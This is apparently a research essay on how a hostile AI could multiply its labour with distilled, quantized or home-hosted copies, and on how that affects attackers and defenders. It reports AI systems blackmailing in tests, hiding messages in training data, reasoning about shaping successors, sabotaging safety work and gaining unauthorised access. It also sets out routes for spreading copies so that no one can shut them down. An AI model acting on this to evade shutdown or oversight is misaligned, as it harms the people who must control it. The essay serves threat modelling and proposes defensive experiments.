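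Google found that some traits pass between its own models. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* studies supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a developer trains a model on example answers. After this stage, Gemini models sometimes expressed negative emotions, got confused about the date, or resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Removing the examples that showed these behaviours did surprisingly little to prevent them. The blackmail and date confusion persisted when the team trained Gemini 3 Flash on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it used answers written by Olmo, an open model from another developer. Olmo may simply not be capable enough to blackmail anyone.

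So a family of models can share a bad habit that nobody intended, and screening the data won't reliably remove it. But an aim such as helping a particular AI to gain power is much more complex than an odd habit, so a student could easily learn a distorted version of it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* gives examples of such distortion, from students that were distilled from models with deliberately implanted quirks and then asked about their behaviour. One teacher gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, but its students often confessed to being positive towards any AI safety researcher. Another teacher hid messages about AI welfare in text that it expected to become training data. Its student often said that it inserted something, but sometimes described this as debugging information or a watermark.

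*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that these invented motives are rare, and a model may not act on a motive it confesses to. Still, it would be a problem for the parent if a copy meant to protect it had learned to protect any AI that asked for help. The confessions would also be useful to investigators, who could question a small student about a parent that was much better at keeping secrets.

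A student model may not pick up traits that never appear in its teacher's answers. Developers sometimes use unlearning, which is training meant to remove a dangerous skill from a model, but a little further training usually brings the skill back because the weights still contain it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a student, starting from random weights, to imitate a model that had been through unlearning. The student learned the behaviour they wanted without the hidden skill.

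Lee and colleagues studied skills, but the same reasoning probably applies to aims. If so, a misaligned AI that behaved well to avoid detection would have trouble passing its aims on through distillation. The better it kept them out of its answers, the less its students would pick them up. It could get around this only by deliberately planting something in the answers to pass them on.

### Planting aims on purpose

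In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic told Claude to produce training examples that would misalign a small model and also pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses to screen real training data. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

Claude had advantages that a misaligned AI inside a company might not have. It was following orders, so it didn't have to hide what it was doing, and it could practise against the monitor. Real training data also goes through other defences. Balcells Obeso and colleagues only needed the small model to become misaligned in some way, whereas an AI recruiting allies would need its students to share its aims, which is harder.

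Screening can also miss data that is harmless by itself. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each beginning with a prompt that told the model its only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, the same as before training. When the cheating examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest were clean examples with an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 16% under the cheating prompt but did not change under an ordinary prompt.

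The researchers explain that the clean examples turned the special prompt into a trigger, because without them nothing in the data linked the trait to the prompt rather than to the task itself. An AI that could influence a small part of its successor's data might use this to create copies that behave normally until they see an agreed phrase. But it would have to know what the rest of the data contained, and a 16% rate is far from reliable obedience.

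An AI would also need a reason to interfere with its successors' training. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found reasoning of this kind in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that in ordinary tests that didn't mention training, the model sometimes considered how its answers might be used to train later models. In some cases it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when choosing what to do.

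GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning and behave well during training to keep those goals from being changed. Højmark and Newman think the habit probably grew out of reinforcement learning, which taught the model to think hard about how its work would be graded. If so, other developers who use reinforcement learning heavily may see it too. *Training Agents on the Aftermath of Their Actions* mentions that some models describe later versions as their future selves, which would make them more likely to treat a successor as an ally.

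GLM-5.3 did the reasoning without being told to, while Claude wrote the data only because researchers told it to. A model that did both unprompted would be much more worrying than either. Models may also influence their successors without planning to. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly shape later, more powerful ones. This influence would preserve good behaviour as well as bad.

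### Weak copies as allies

Many jobs don't require a copy to share its parent's aims. In the MAKER experiment, each copy that helped solve the Towers of Hanoi saw only what it needed to choose one move. A copy given one small step of a hacking campaign might not know what the work was for, so it would have little reason to refuse and nothing to tell investigators.

Keeping its aims secret from the weak copies would use some of the parent's compute, because its strong copies would have to do all the planning and interpret the results. This would limit how much the weak copies could add. Copies that understood and shared the aims could work longer without supervision, but they would have to make more decisions themselves.

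Weak models are poor at some of these decisions. The small models that Suvarna and colleagues tested, for example, often couldn't tell their own failures from successes. A copy that misjudged its situation this badly might wrongly decide that the takeover had begun, or confide in a police officer posing as another copy.

With many copies, even rare mistakes become likely. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of doing something that exposes the whole operation. With 100 copies, the chance that at least one does so on a given day is about 1%. With 100,000 copies, it is more than 99.99%. An AI that needed secrecy might therefore prefer a few strong copies even when it had plenty of chips, and use large numbers of weak ones only after it no longer had to hide. It could also tell each copy too little to expose much, as in the Hanoi example.

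Other people could also turn the copies against their parent. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic, which published the test, competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI, and reported that the same attacks failed against its own safeguarded models. GLM-5.3 is not a small model, and the test measured whether it would help with harmful requests, not whether it would turn against another AI. But if strangers can easily get a model to break its developer's rules, they might just as easily get it to break a hostile AI's rules.

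If the copies were identical, defenders who captured one machine with the weights on it could try unlimited prompts until one subverted the model, and that prompt would probably work on every other copy. They could also put a hidden trigger into an open model and wait for an AI to download it. A parent model could reduce these risks by checking on its copies, changing their weights regularly or using several different models, but each of these would use some of the compute that small copies were supposed to save.

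Training copies to break rules could also backfire. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, an AI safety researcher, describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during its training at Anthropic. The model became misaligned more broadly, and when Anthropic used it on a real software project for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. If a hostile AI trained its copies to cheat and deceive, they might cheat and deceive it too.

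### An experiment with an implanted aim

Researchers could measure how well aims survive by giving a large open model a harmless hidden one, such as steering people towards a fictional charity whenever it thinks nobody is checking. They would then make cheaper copies of it in several ways:

- quantized versions at 4, 3 and 2 bits
- small students trained on text in which the aim shows
- small students trained on the same text after a filter has removed every visible sign of it
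- small students trained only on unrelated work, such as programming

*Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* already varies some of the relevant conditions, including the prompts and whether the student shares its teacher's base model. The new experiment should also include students trained from a version of the same teacher without the implanted aim, to show how often a student would recommend the charity by chance.

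The researchers would put every copy in situations its training hadn't covered and count how often it acted on the aim. They would also have copies work together for several days without the parent, while a second team tried to talk them out of the aim or get them to reveal it. The number of attempts the second team needed would show how far a hostile AI could trust its copies.

If the students kept the aim after training on filtered data, developers couldn't rely on filtering to make safe small models from a large one they didn't fully trust. If the students lost the aim, an AI would have to train its copies on unfiltered data to pass it on, somewhere its developer couldn't see. The 2-bit versions would be worth testing even though they work badly, because the tests would show whether a model loses its aims before or after it loses its skills.

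## Whether home computers and phones could host the copies

A gaming computer can run a model with about 30 billion parameters at a useful speed, and a phone can run one with about 2 billion. Copies on such machines would be outside the data centres that Epoch AI counted, and no single company could switch them all off. But each machine can run only a few copies, owners turn their machines off, and home internet connections are too slow for many machines to run a large model well together. By the estimate below, a million good gaming computers would run about as many copies as half a percent of the GB200 and GB300 chips that NVIDIA sold by the end of 2025.

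### Memory and bandwidth

Like a data-centre chip, a home computer has to hold the model's weights and the copy's context memory, and reread the active weights and the context for every token. Its top speed for one copy is therefore roughly

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / (active weights + context memory)

with bandwidth in gigabytes a second and the other two in gigabytes. For a short text, the context memory is small enough to ignore. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could write at most 74 tokens a second with a 27-billion-parameter model, which fills 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. A basic recent MacBook reads about 120 gigabytes a second and would reach 9, close to the speed of human thought that Epoch AI assumed when it counted digital workers.

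A sparse model can therefore be much faster on the same device, if it fits.

| Model | Memory for the weights at 4 bits | Read per token | Top speed at 1,000 GB/s | Top speed at 120 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 74 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10 GB | 1.8 GB | 556 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 61 GB | 5 GB | 200 | 24 |

Real speeds are lower, especially for sparse models, because other parts of the calculation come to take up most of the time. No gaming card can hold Qwen3.5-122B, but some expensive desktops and laptops have enough memory shared between the processor and graphics chip. Puri found that the bandwidth of MacBook chips has risen steadily, and notes that US export controls cover many data-centre chips but no MacBooks.

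Long texts are a bigger problem at home than in a data centre. Qwen3-32B, an older model of about the right size, needs roughly 260 kilobytes of context memory per token at 16 bits. Its weights take 16 of an RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes, which leaves room for about 30,000 tokens. The median request in SemiAnalysis's coding sessions had 88,000 tokens, so it would need 23 gigabytes for context alone. With 30,000 tokens in memory, the card's top speed falls to about 42 tokens a second, because it has to read the context as well as the weights. Newer models store context more compactly, but a home copy would still have to work with shorter texts than a copy in a data centre, or keep summarising what it had done.

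### What a home computer can run

Google's Gemma 4 models are an example of what home computers and phones could run in 2026. According to the unsigned blog Intelligibberish (2026), the 31-billion-parameter version needs about 20 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter and writes more than 30 tokens a second on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes, about half the speed the bandwidth rule allows. A sparse version with 26 billion parameters writes more than 40 tokens a second. The smallest version, E2B, fits in about 1.5 gigabytes and writes more than 60 tokens a second on small devices such as phones.

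In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one top gaming card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, with the best models of any kind. The single-card models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74% on the hardest part of GPQA, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024. By August 2025 the frontier had advanced to GPT-5, which scored 85%.

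The gap in practical work is probably wider than benchmarks suggest. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. The essay *How far behind are open models?* estimates that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. If the same is true of home models, they trail the frontier by one to two years.

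Another forecast implies a similar figure. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk at an engineering conference, Osman (2026) predicted that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open model, in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, so by that measure a home computer would be about two years behind them.

The best open models of any size are much closer to closed models. They trailed by an average of four months in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and by six to seven months at hacking in October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But they need far more memory than a home computer has.

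Phones are a worse option than home computers. Few have more than 16 gigabytes of memory, which the operating system and other apps also use, and long calculations heat them up and drain the battery. A phone could run a 2-billion-parameter model for narrow work such as sorting messages, but none of the models with fewer than 14 billion parameters succeeded in the Fudan team's self-replication tests.

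### Adding up the devices

Memory bandwidth allows a rough comparison between homes and data centres. By multiplying the estimated shipments of each type of AI chip by its bandwidth, Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips shipped since 2022 could together read 70 million terabytes a second. Stewart dates this total to the end of 2025.

The best available figures for homes are forecasts. Shops and computer makers received 11.8 million desktop graphics cards in the first quarter of 2026, and Wccftech's *Sluggish PC Segment Sees Discrete GPUs Decline By 0.6%* reports a forecast of 183 million in use by 2029. Jon Peddie Research, the market research firm that produced both sets of figures, expects 3 billion PC graphics processors by then if built-in graphics chips and laptops are included. The bandwidth per device in this table is an assumption.

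| Devices | Number | Bandwidth each | Total | Compared with AI chips at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All PC graphics processors | 3 billion | 0.1 TB/s | 300 million TB/s | 430% |
| Desktop graphics cards | 183 million | 0.4 TB/s | 73 million TB/s | 105% |
| A tenth of those cards, with enough memory for a 27-billion-parameter model | 18 million | 1 TB/s | 18 million TB/s | 26% |
| One million such cards | 1 million | 1 TB/s | 1 million TB/s | 1.4% |

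The first two rows include many machines that couldn't hold a useful model. The third row is more realistic, but its figure of one tenth is a guess, because the forecast counts cards of every memory size. The data centres are also growing much faster. Epoch AI found that their total bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year. If that continued through 2026, every percentage in the table should now be about a quarter as large.

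These figures still overstate how well home computers compare with data centres, because a data centre runs more copies on the same bandwidth. A GB300 chip reads about 8 terabytes a second and ran 57.5 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the AA-AgentPerf test, or about seven copies for each terabyte a second. Those copies had an average of 27,000 tokens of input. A home card running Qwen3-32B has room for only one copy with that much input, so a million home cards would run a million copies. About 17,000 GB300 chips could run as many copies of V4 Pro, a much stronger model. All 18 million cards in the third row would run as many copies as about 320,000 GB300 chips, which is roughly a tenth of the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025.

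Home computers do better on jobs that need little text. Seven copies of Qwen3-32B with 4,000 tokens each would fit on one graphics card and share one set of weights, so together they could write about 300 tokens a second. An AI could use home computers for work divided into very small steps, as in the MAKER experiment. Data centres also gain from short texts, so home computers would still lag behind them.

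These calculations also assume that every card runs 24 hours a day. If the average gaming computer is on for six hours a day, a million of them do the work of 250,000 that are always on.

### Splitting one model between homes

An AI might pool many home computers to run a model too large for any one of them. The usual method is to give each machine a block of consecutive layers. The first machine processes a token through its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on to the last, which produces the next token. That token must then go through the whole chain before the model can produce another.

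The result that passes between machines is small. For a model the size of GPT-3, it is about 24 kilobytes per token, which takes 2 milliseconds on a 100-megabit connection. The larger problem is the delay before each message arrives, which is often tens of milliseconds between distant homes. For one copy, the time per token is

sum over all machines of (computing time + delay + message size / connection speed)

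Kimi K3's published weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so they would fill 65 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the memory needed for context. With a delay of 20 milliseconds between machines, each token would take at least 1.3 seconds, even if the cards computed instantly. At that rate, the 413 tokens of a median coding request would take about nine minutes. A data centre avoids this because its chips are a few metres apart and have connections hundreds or thousands of times faster than those in homes.

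*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes Petals, a system that ran the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM across 14 servers in Europe and North America. The servers belonged to individuals and university laboratories, and most had gaming or workstation graphics cards. Together they generated 0.83 tokens a second for one user, while a single computer loading the weights piece by piece from its main memory could reach at most 0.18.

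Borzunov and colleagues also tested connection speed and delay separately, running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three servers. Cutting the connection from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits a second did not slow text generation. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 milliseconds slowed it from 2.29 to 1.57 tokens a second.

A newer system, BloomBee, is meant to offset the delay by having the cards work on other copies while messages travel. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, used it to run a 30-billion-parameter model on three cards in California, New Jersey and Canada. It wrote a total of 108 tokens a second across 32 copies, or about 3.4 per copy, compared with a total of 89 for Petals. The texts were only 128 tokens long. At 4 bits per weight, the whole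 model would fit on one RTX 4090, which could write up to 67 tokens a second for a single copy without any network.

BloomBee can also use a small model to guess several tokens ahead, so that the chain checks them all in one trip. This means fewer trips but larger messages. Guessing ahead raised throughput by 12.5% on a data-centre network and by 1% at 500 megabits a second, but at 250 megabits a second it lowered throughput from 95 tokens a second to 75. Home connections typically run at 20 to 500 megabits a second, so guessing ahead would help few of them.

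Sending data between machines can take much longer than the computing. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a system that splits each model among as few machines as possible and uses the remaining machines to run more copies of the whole model. On seven gaming cards in separate data centres, the system completed 0.40 requests a second with Qwen3-32B under heavy load, compared with 0.11 for a rival system. Taken to its limit, this approach favours a model small enough to fit on one machine.

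Machines that drop out are another problem. If each of the 65 cards holding Kimi K3 were available 90% of the time, all 65 would be available at once only about 0.1% of the time. Keeping three cards for each part would raise this to about 94%, but one copy of the model would then need 195 cards. Petals can recover from a failure because the user's computer keeps the data it sent to each server and can resend it to a replacement. In a test with a small model, when one message in a thousand failed, Petals generated 7.8 tokens a second over a 1,024-token text, while a simpler system that started again after every failure generated 0.5.

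Small copies in different homes could still work together by exchanging written messages, and a thousand tokens of text are only about 4 kilobytes. A delay of a tenth of a second before each message would matter very little, although it would slow the copies greatly if it came before every token.

### What hijacked and exposed machines show

Criminals have built botnets, large networks of other people's computers, for decades. The Conficker worm infected several million Windows computers within months of appearing in 2008. Security companies and internet authorities soon cut its operators off from most of them, but hundreds of thousands of computers were still infected six years later. In 2016, Mirai took over about 600,000 devices at its peak, mostly cameras and home routers. European and American police dismantled Emotet, one of the largest criminal botnets, in January 2021, but it was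 back by November.

An AI couldn't simply match these numbers, because botnets mostly send spam, steal passwords or flood websites with traffic, which almost any device can do. Mirai's cameras and routers couldn't have held even a very small language model. An AI would need the minority of computers with good graphics cards. Conficker also showed that an infected computer is of little use once its operator loses contact with it. Copies of a language model could keep working without instructions, but they would have to decide for themselves what to do.

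Many people have already put language models on computers that strangers can reach. Some users of Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware, have opened it to the whole internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security research group SentinelLABS and Censys, which maps the internet, found 175,108 of these servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for 76% of all sightings. Nearly half of all the servers let the model use tools, which in some cases means running programs.

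This is a precedent for AI running on scattered machines with nobody in charge, but it supplies very little compute. If every core server ran one copy, together they would host as many copies as about 400 GB300 chips. The models were also weak. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which were already old.

At least one malware prototype has used a local model. In August 2025 the security company ESET reported PromptLock, a ransomware program that used gpt-oss-20b through Ollama to write its own scripts. Researchers at New York University then said they had made it as an experiment. PromptLock used the model as one component of an ordinary attack, which is much less demanding than running an AI agent that pursues its own aims.

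### What an AI would gain by scattering its copies

The main advantage of home devices is that no one could switch off all the copies from a single place. SentinelLABS concludes that no central action could shut down the Ollama servers. A cloud company can close a customer's account, but it has no such power over a computer in someone's home. The researchers also couldn't tell what kind of network 16 to 19% of the servers were on, so the police might not know whom to contact.

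Governments would struggle to keep the copies off home computers and phones by restricting hardware. Puri found that ordinary businesses and scientists need more compute than several kinds of online crime do, so a limit low enough to stop the crimes would also stop much of the legitimate work. Limits on gaming cards would have the same problem.

The first problem for the AI is that owners may notice it. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, so running it at full power all day would add about 11 kilowatt-hours to a household's electricity use, or roughly $2 a day at American prices. The fans would be loud, and games would run badly. The AI could use the card less, but then it would get less done.

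Central control is also stronger than the Ollama case suggests, because the owners of those servers installed the program on purpose. If copies ran without permission, Microsoft, Apple and antivirus companies could send updates that removed them from most computers. Some machines would miss the updates, as they did with Conficker, but these would often be old computers without good graphics cards.

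Running the same model on every computer would make the copies easier to remove, because they would share flaws. SentinelLABS found that 48% of the servers used one particular 4-bit format, so a flaw in how software handles that format could affect a large share of them at once. Switching a million computers to another model would be slow, since sending 13.5 gigabytes to each means moving 13.5 petabytes.

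Home computers suit an AI whose main goal is survival, because a few thousand surviving copies might be enough to start again. They are much less suited to an AI that needs a lot of labour. An AI could also keep a few strong copies in rented data centres and use homes as a backup, but the home copies would lose access to the strong model if someone shut the data centres down.

### A count and a trial

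The simplest missing figure is the number of home computers that could run a given model, broken down by memory, bandwidth and hours of use. Valve, which runs the games service Steam, already publishes a monthly survey of its users' hardware that includes graphics memory. If Valve or an operating-system maker added bandwidth and the hours each machine is on, researchers could replace most of the assumptions in the table above. Epoch AI could also repeat its 2025 comparison using tasks that take hours, since the lag on short exam questions may be a poor guide to the lag on agents' work.

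A trial could then measure how much useful work the machines do. Researchers would run agents powered by a 27-billion-parameter model on the computers of several thousand volunteers for a month. The agents would work through a list of ordinary software and research tasks, and a rack of GB300 chips running a large open model would work through the same list. The researchers would count the tasks completed per computer per day, including in each day the time when volunteers had their machines switched off.

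Some volunteers would agree not to be told which weeks the agents were running, and would report whenever they suspected it. At the end, an antivirus company would try to remove the agents from every machine as fast as it could. If most volunteers noticed within a few days and an update removed nearly all the copies, homes would give an AI only a brief refuge. If few noticed and thousands of copies remained after a month, governments would need a plan for removing an AI from private computers, even if those computers added little to its total labour.

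## How much the compute limit loosens

Home computers would add little to a hostile AI's labour, so most of the gain from smaller models would have to come from running them on data-centre chips, alongside a few copies of a strong model. On mixed work, this would probably let the chips do 1.5 to 5 times as much. The price of a given level of AI performance falls by that much within about a year, and the AI's opponents could use smaller models too. The AI would gain an advantage only if smaller models helped it more than they helped its opponents, which may be the case for some kinds of hacking.

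### One estimate of the gain

Suppose a group of chips running only frontier copies would take 100 days to finish a project, and 20 of those days go on work that only a frontier model can do. If 11 copies of a cheaper model fit on the hardware of one frontier copy, the other 80 days shrink to about 7. The project then takes 27 days, so the chips do 3.7 times as much work. For a copy ratio *r* and a share *f* of the work that needs the frontier model, the general formula is

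gain = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *r*)

*f* is a share of compute, not of tasks. Based on Epoch AI's population counts, *r* is between 11 and 58. If weak copies need *m* times as many tokens as frontier copies for the same task, *r*/*m* replaces *r*. The last two columns of the table assume *m* = 4.

| Share that needs the frontier model | *r* = 11 | *r* = 58 | *r* = 11, four times the tokens | *r* = 58, four times the tokens |
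|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 3.7 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 5% | 7.3 | 15 | 2.5 | 8.7 |

The copy ratio hardly matters when half the work needs the frontier model. When only 5% does, the ratio matters a lot, and so do the extra tokens that weak copies use. The figure of four times as many tokens is a guess and could be too low, since Ruiloba Portilla's comparison on science questions implied about 14. With 14 times the tokens and a copy ratio of 11, weak copies would do less work per chip than frontier copies, so an AI would have no reason to use them. With the same token use, a ratio of 58 and 20% of the work reserved for the frontier model, they would still raise output 2.5-fold.

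Ordinary work gives only a rough guide to *f* in a takeover. In ordinary work, *f* ranged from at most 7% for a banking agent to 30 to 60% for the agents in NVIDIA's study, and it could be 80% for original research. For a campaign that mixes these kinds of work, 20 to 50% seems reasonable, which gives a gain of between 1.5 and 4.7.

The compute limit loosens much less than the copy counts suggest. All the chips that Epoch AI counted could hold 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. But if 20% of the work needed a frontier model, a mixture of V4 Pro and frontier copies on those chips would do only as much work as about 150 to 630 million frontier copies. Switching to an even smaller model wouldn't help much, because the gain over using only frontier copies can't exceed a factor of 5 when 20% of the work needs a frontier model.

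### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a task finished by a weak copy as equal to one finished by a strong copy. If frontier copies had to redo 5% of the weak copies' work, the gain at a ratio of 11 and an *f* of 20% would fall from 3.7 to 3.2. Uncaught mistakes would do more damage, but the formula can't show how much.

It also leaves out coordination. The teams that Kim and colleagues tested spent much of their budget on messages when each step depended on the last, and a population 50 times as large would have far more messages to send. An AI could avoid most of this by giving each copy a separate job, if the work can be divided that way.

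Running many smaller copies increases total output, but not necessarily speed. A weak copy that needs four times as many tokens as a strong one takes four times as long at the same writing speed, however many other copies are running. This delay could decide a contest with defenders who respond within hours. An AI with only a handful of chips might also lack the memory to hold a strong and a weak model at once.

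These omissions all make the formula too generous, but its assumption that the AI needs hard and routine work in fixed proportions makes it too strict. An AI that had already planned millions of simple conversations with voters could use as much routine work as its chips allowed. For that job, *f* would be close to zero, and the gain would approach the full copy ratio.

### Falling prices

The calculation so far compares models that exist at the same date, but over time developers also find cheaper ways to reach any given level of ability. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI study of the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. When OpenAI released o3 in January 2025, a score of 75% on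 the hardest part of GPQA cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

Prices were falling 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a given score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for new abilities. If so, some of the early fall came from shrinking profit margins, which wouldn't help an AI that ran its own copies. A reader, Nils Lehr, raised the opposite problem, that AI companies may be selling below cost while investors cover their losses.

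Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall lower, at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In one example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. The article adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, because distilled models do unusually well on them, and that the fall could slow once models reach the smallest size that still makes a good general agent.

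*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. It estimates that prices, adjusted for model quality, roughly halved in a year. The price of each completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than tokens got cheaper. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those with signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the answers in training, changed the estimated yearly decline by about two-thirds.

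Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that can reach a fixed standard, while Zhu follows what a buyer pays as newer models reason for longer. An AI sending out simple scams needs only to meet a fixed standard, so it would benefit from most of the 13-fold fall. An AI trying to outwit the best defenders would want the strongest model and the longest reasoning available, and its costs might not fall at all.

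The fall in prices also helps show how large a fourfold gain from mixing models is. Prices fall fourfold in six to seven months at a rate of 13-fold a year, and in about ten months at 5-fold a year. An AI limited to chips it already had would benefit only from better software. If the software for running models improves as fast as Gundlach and colleagues assumed for training algorithms, 2.8-fold a year, a fourfold gain would take about 16 months. So an AI that mixed models well would be less than a year and a half ahead of one that used only frontier copies. The gains from mixing models and from falling prices shouldn't be multiplied together, because distillation is one of the reasons prices fall.

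Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because frontier models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. Cheaper tokens haven't made chips plentiful either, since usage has grown faster than supply. Li and Bye think the new data centres could still leave a glut of AI agents if demand grows too slowly. Chip rental prices would then fall, and a hostile AI could afford more chips.

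### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues base their argument on two effects of cheaper AI. The access effect is that more people can afford a model with a given level of performance. For example, GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model than before.

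Suppose a company can spend 100 times as much on each task as an escaped AI, and the price of a given level of performance falls tenfold each year. In two years, the escaped AI can afford the abilities the company has now, but by then the company can afford better ones, so the escaped AI is still two years behind.

Whether two years matters depends on the target. A server that nobody has updated since 2024 is as easy to break into in 2028 as it was in 2024, so an attacker needs only enough ability to exploit it once. The access effect matters most against such targets, and the abilities of the best models make no difference unless someone uses them to repair the server. The performance effect matters more against an opponent who keeps improving, such as a bank whose security staff use the latest models. Tabarrok's argument is about the performance effect, so it gives little reason to think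 old servers are safe.

### When equal access cancels the gain

An AI that controls a share *s* of the chips has

(*g*_AI / *g*_opp) × *s* / (1 − *s*)

times as much labour as its opponents, where *g*_AI and *g*_opp are the gains each side gets from mixing models. Equal gains cancel. With 10% of the chips, the AI would need a gain nine times its opponents' to draw level.

The attacker could gain much more than the defender. Suppose an attack is mostly routine, so *f* is 5%, while half of the defence needs judgement that only a frontier model has. At a copy ratio of 58, the attacker gains a factor of 15 and the defender a factor of 2. The attacking AI, with 10% of the chips, would then have about 85% as much labour as its opponents, even though both sides could use the same models.

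Real attacks and defences may not differ in this way. An attacker can test an exploit automatically, whereas a defender needs judgement to decide whether to disconnect a hospital's network over a suspicious login. But defenders often have the source code and can test their repairs automatically, so much of their work may suit weak copies too.

Attackers have a further advantage when a single success is enough. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 independent attempts to break into an organisation, and each has a 0.1% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 63%. If smaller models let it make 10,000 attempts, success is almost certain. Defenders with the same models can bring the chance back to 63% only if ten times the labour lets them cut the chance per attempt to 0.01%. If extra defensive work reduces the risk by less than the extra attacking work adds, giving both sides smaller models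 makes a successful attack more likely.

One success is sometimes enough for defenders too. Once they find and fix a flaw in a widely used program and people install the update, attackers who haven't already used the flaw no longer can. Pilz and colleagues add that the largest companies could defend others with systems that automatically detect and respond to attacks. These companies could run more copies, or faster ones, than an attacker, even if their models stopped improving.

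All of this assumes that the defenders' models are on the defenders' side. Anthropic says it wants to give defenders the most powerful tools first, but in July 2026 it reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. If the hostile AI were a leading company's best model, many defenders would be relying on copies of it. They might have to fall back on older or weaker models that they trusted more, which would leave the hostile AI with the better models.

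### Hacking in 2026

Hacking is the area where attackers and defenders have both had cheap, capable models for some time. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, reports that polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This fits the view that defenders' access to better models has kept up with attackers', at least for individuals. But three months is a short time, and a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies.

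*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists published cyberattacks in which attackers used AI or probably did: 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI did some of the attacking itself in none of the 2024 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. The list includes only attacks that somebody wrote about, so part of the increase may be growing interest in the subject. It names the AI model in only 119 of its 289 cases since 2023, so it can't be used to count how many attacks used cheap models.

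EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026) reports that the security company Sygnia counted three times as many attacks in October as a year earlier. On 29 October alone, it turned away as many victims as in the first half of the year. Other companies stayed near the previous year's level. International Business Times' *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Are Overwhelming Security Firms, Leaving Hacking Victims Without Help* (2026) describes a Reuters survey that found sharp increases in attacks and strained response teams worldwide. Whatever caused the increase, the strained companies evidently couldn't add copies of a model fast enough to handle it, which suggests that helping a victim still depends on scarce people.

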